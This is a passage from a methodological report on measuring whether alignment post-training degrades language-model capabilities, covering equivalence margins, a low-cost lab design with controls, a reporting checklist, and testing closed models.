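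The table is reasonable evidence that ABS-Align didn't cause a general collapse. It doesn't show that the effect on capabilities was negligible, because several scores fell by two to four points and the researchers set no margin for what counts as negligible. It provides almost no evidence about instruction following, which none of the five benchmarks tests directly. The paper also reports no confidence intervals, question-level results, or scores for mathematics, programming or factual questions without answer options. If the researchers kept the checkpoints, they could supply most of this without retraining any models.

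### A version for a small laboratory

A laboratory with one 80-gigabyte GPU could run a reduced version on an 8-billion-parameter model. It would test four checkpoints: the model before post-training, the model after post-training, a positive control with one or two layers removed, and a negative control with a new style. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a single layer sharply reduced mathematics scores or barely affected them, depending on the layer. A laboratory can therefore create positive controls with larger or smaller drops in mathematics scores without retraining.

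The test could use 3,500 questions from MMLU, all 1,319 in the GSM8K test set, and 300 factual questions without answer options. The laboratory would score MMLU both by the likelihood of each answer letter and from written answers, and would score the other questions from written answers only. At an average of 300 tokens per reply, each checkpoint would write about 1.5 million tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, all four checkpoints would take less than two hours. Likelihood scoring would add minutes, and the style training might add a few hours.

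Ten GPU hours should therefore leave room for mistakes, and would cost about $30 at $3 an hour. A reasoning model that averages 5,000 tokens per reply would need about seven hours per checkpoint, or 28 hours and $85 for all four. Reading 100 replies from each checkpoint, at half a minute per reply, takes more than three hours, so staff time is likely to cost more than computing.

If 22% of the answers flip, this version has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two points on MMLU, about three on GSM8K and about seven on the open questions. A laboratory that can't add more questions should report those wider margins. If it has to drop a control, it should drop the style training and keep the test of the same weights with two prompts, which takes almost no extra work.

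### What to report

Singh proposes that claims of equivalence report a margin, a paired test at that margin, the flip rate, the required number of questions, and the result for every question. None of the 16 claims in his audit came with question-level results for the tasks they relied on. Verma adds the details of the scoring path to this list. The checklist below combines these proposals with the other steps.

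| Report | Error a reader can then check for | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, margin and number of questions, with the date of the decision | A limit chosen to suit the result | In Singh's standard, but rare in practice |
| Exact checkpoints, prompts, templates, examples and software | A difference in conditions | Widely recommended, often incomplete |
| M, incomplete replies and unreadable answers for each checkpoint | A failure of the scoring path | Published separately, proposed here together |
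| Likelihood and written scores before and after, with an interval for the difference | Dependence on the scoring method | Proposal |
| Examples, answer openings and extra training for each checkpoint | Unequal help | Published for comparing models, extended here to retention |
| Losses, gains and a paired interval | Losses hidden by gains, and chance | Established statistics |
| Results on tasks without options | Losses hidden by recognition or elimination | Established, but often missing |
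| Calibration before and after fitting a temperature | Confidence mistaken for capability | Established measures, rarely reported |
| Results on positive and negative controls | Missed losses and false alarms | Established in neighbouring fields, proposed here for retention |
| Question-level results and departures from the plan | Errors in analysis and relaxed rules | Recommended, but rare |

### When a provider withholds probabilities or the base model

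Outsiders can't run the full comparison on most closed models. If a provider withholds probabilities, outsiders can still grade written answers. If the interface allows random sampling, they can also ask each question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. With 50 samples, the measured frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of about seven percentage points. These frequencies can measure how consistently a model answers, but they can't replace the letter probabilities at a fixed position because they describe whole replies.

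The lack of a base model is a more serious obstacle, because a test of the finished model can't distinguish a capability that post-training removed from one that was never there. Outsiders can compare successive releases instead, but a difference could come from new pretraining, post-training or changes in the serving software. They should save every reply with its date, since a provider may withdraw the older version. They can also test the same release on different days as a negative control, because a new release can't explain any change between those runs.

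Experiments on open-weight models can show whether a scoring method tends to miss losses, but they can't show whether a particular closed model lost capability. The provider has to supply that evidence, and could do so by publishing which questions each checkpoint got right, without releasing the base model or its probabilities. Outsiders could then count the questions whose results changed, calculate paired intervals and apply their own margin. To check how the answers were scored, they would also need the models' replies or an independent evaluator with access to both checkpoints.
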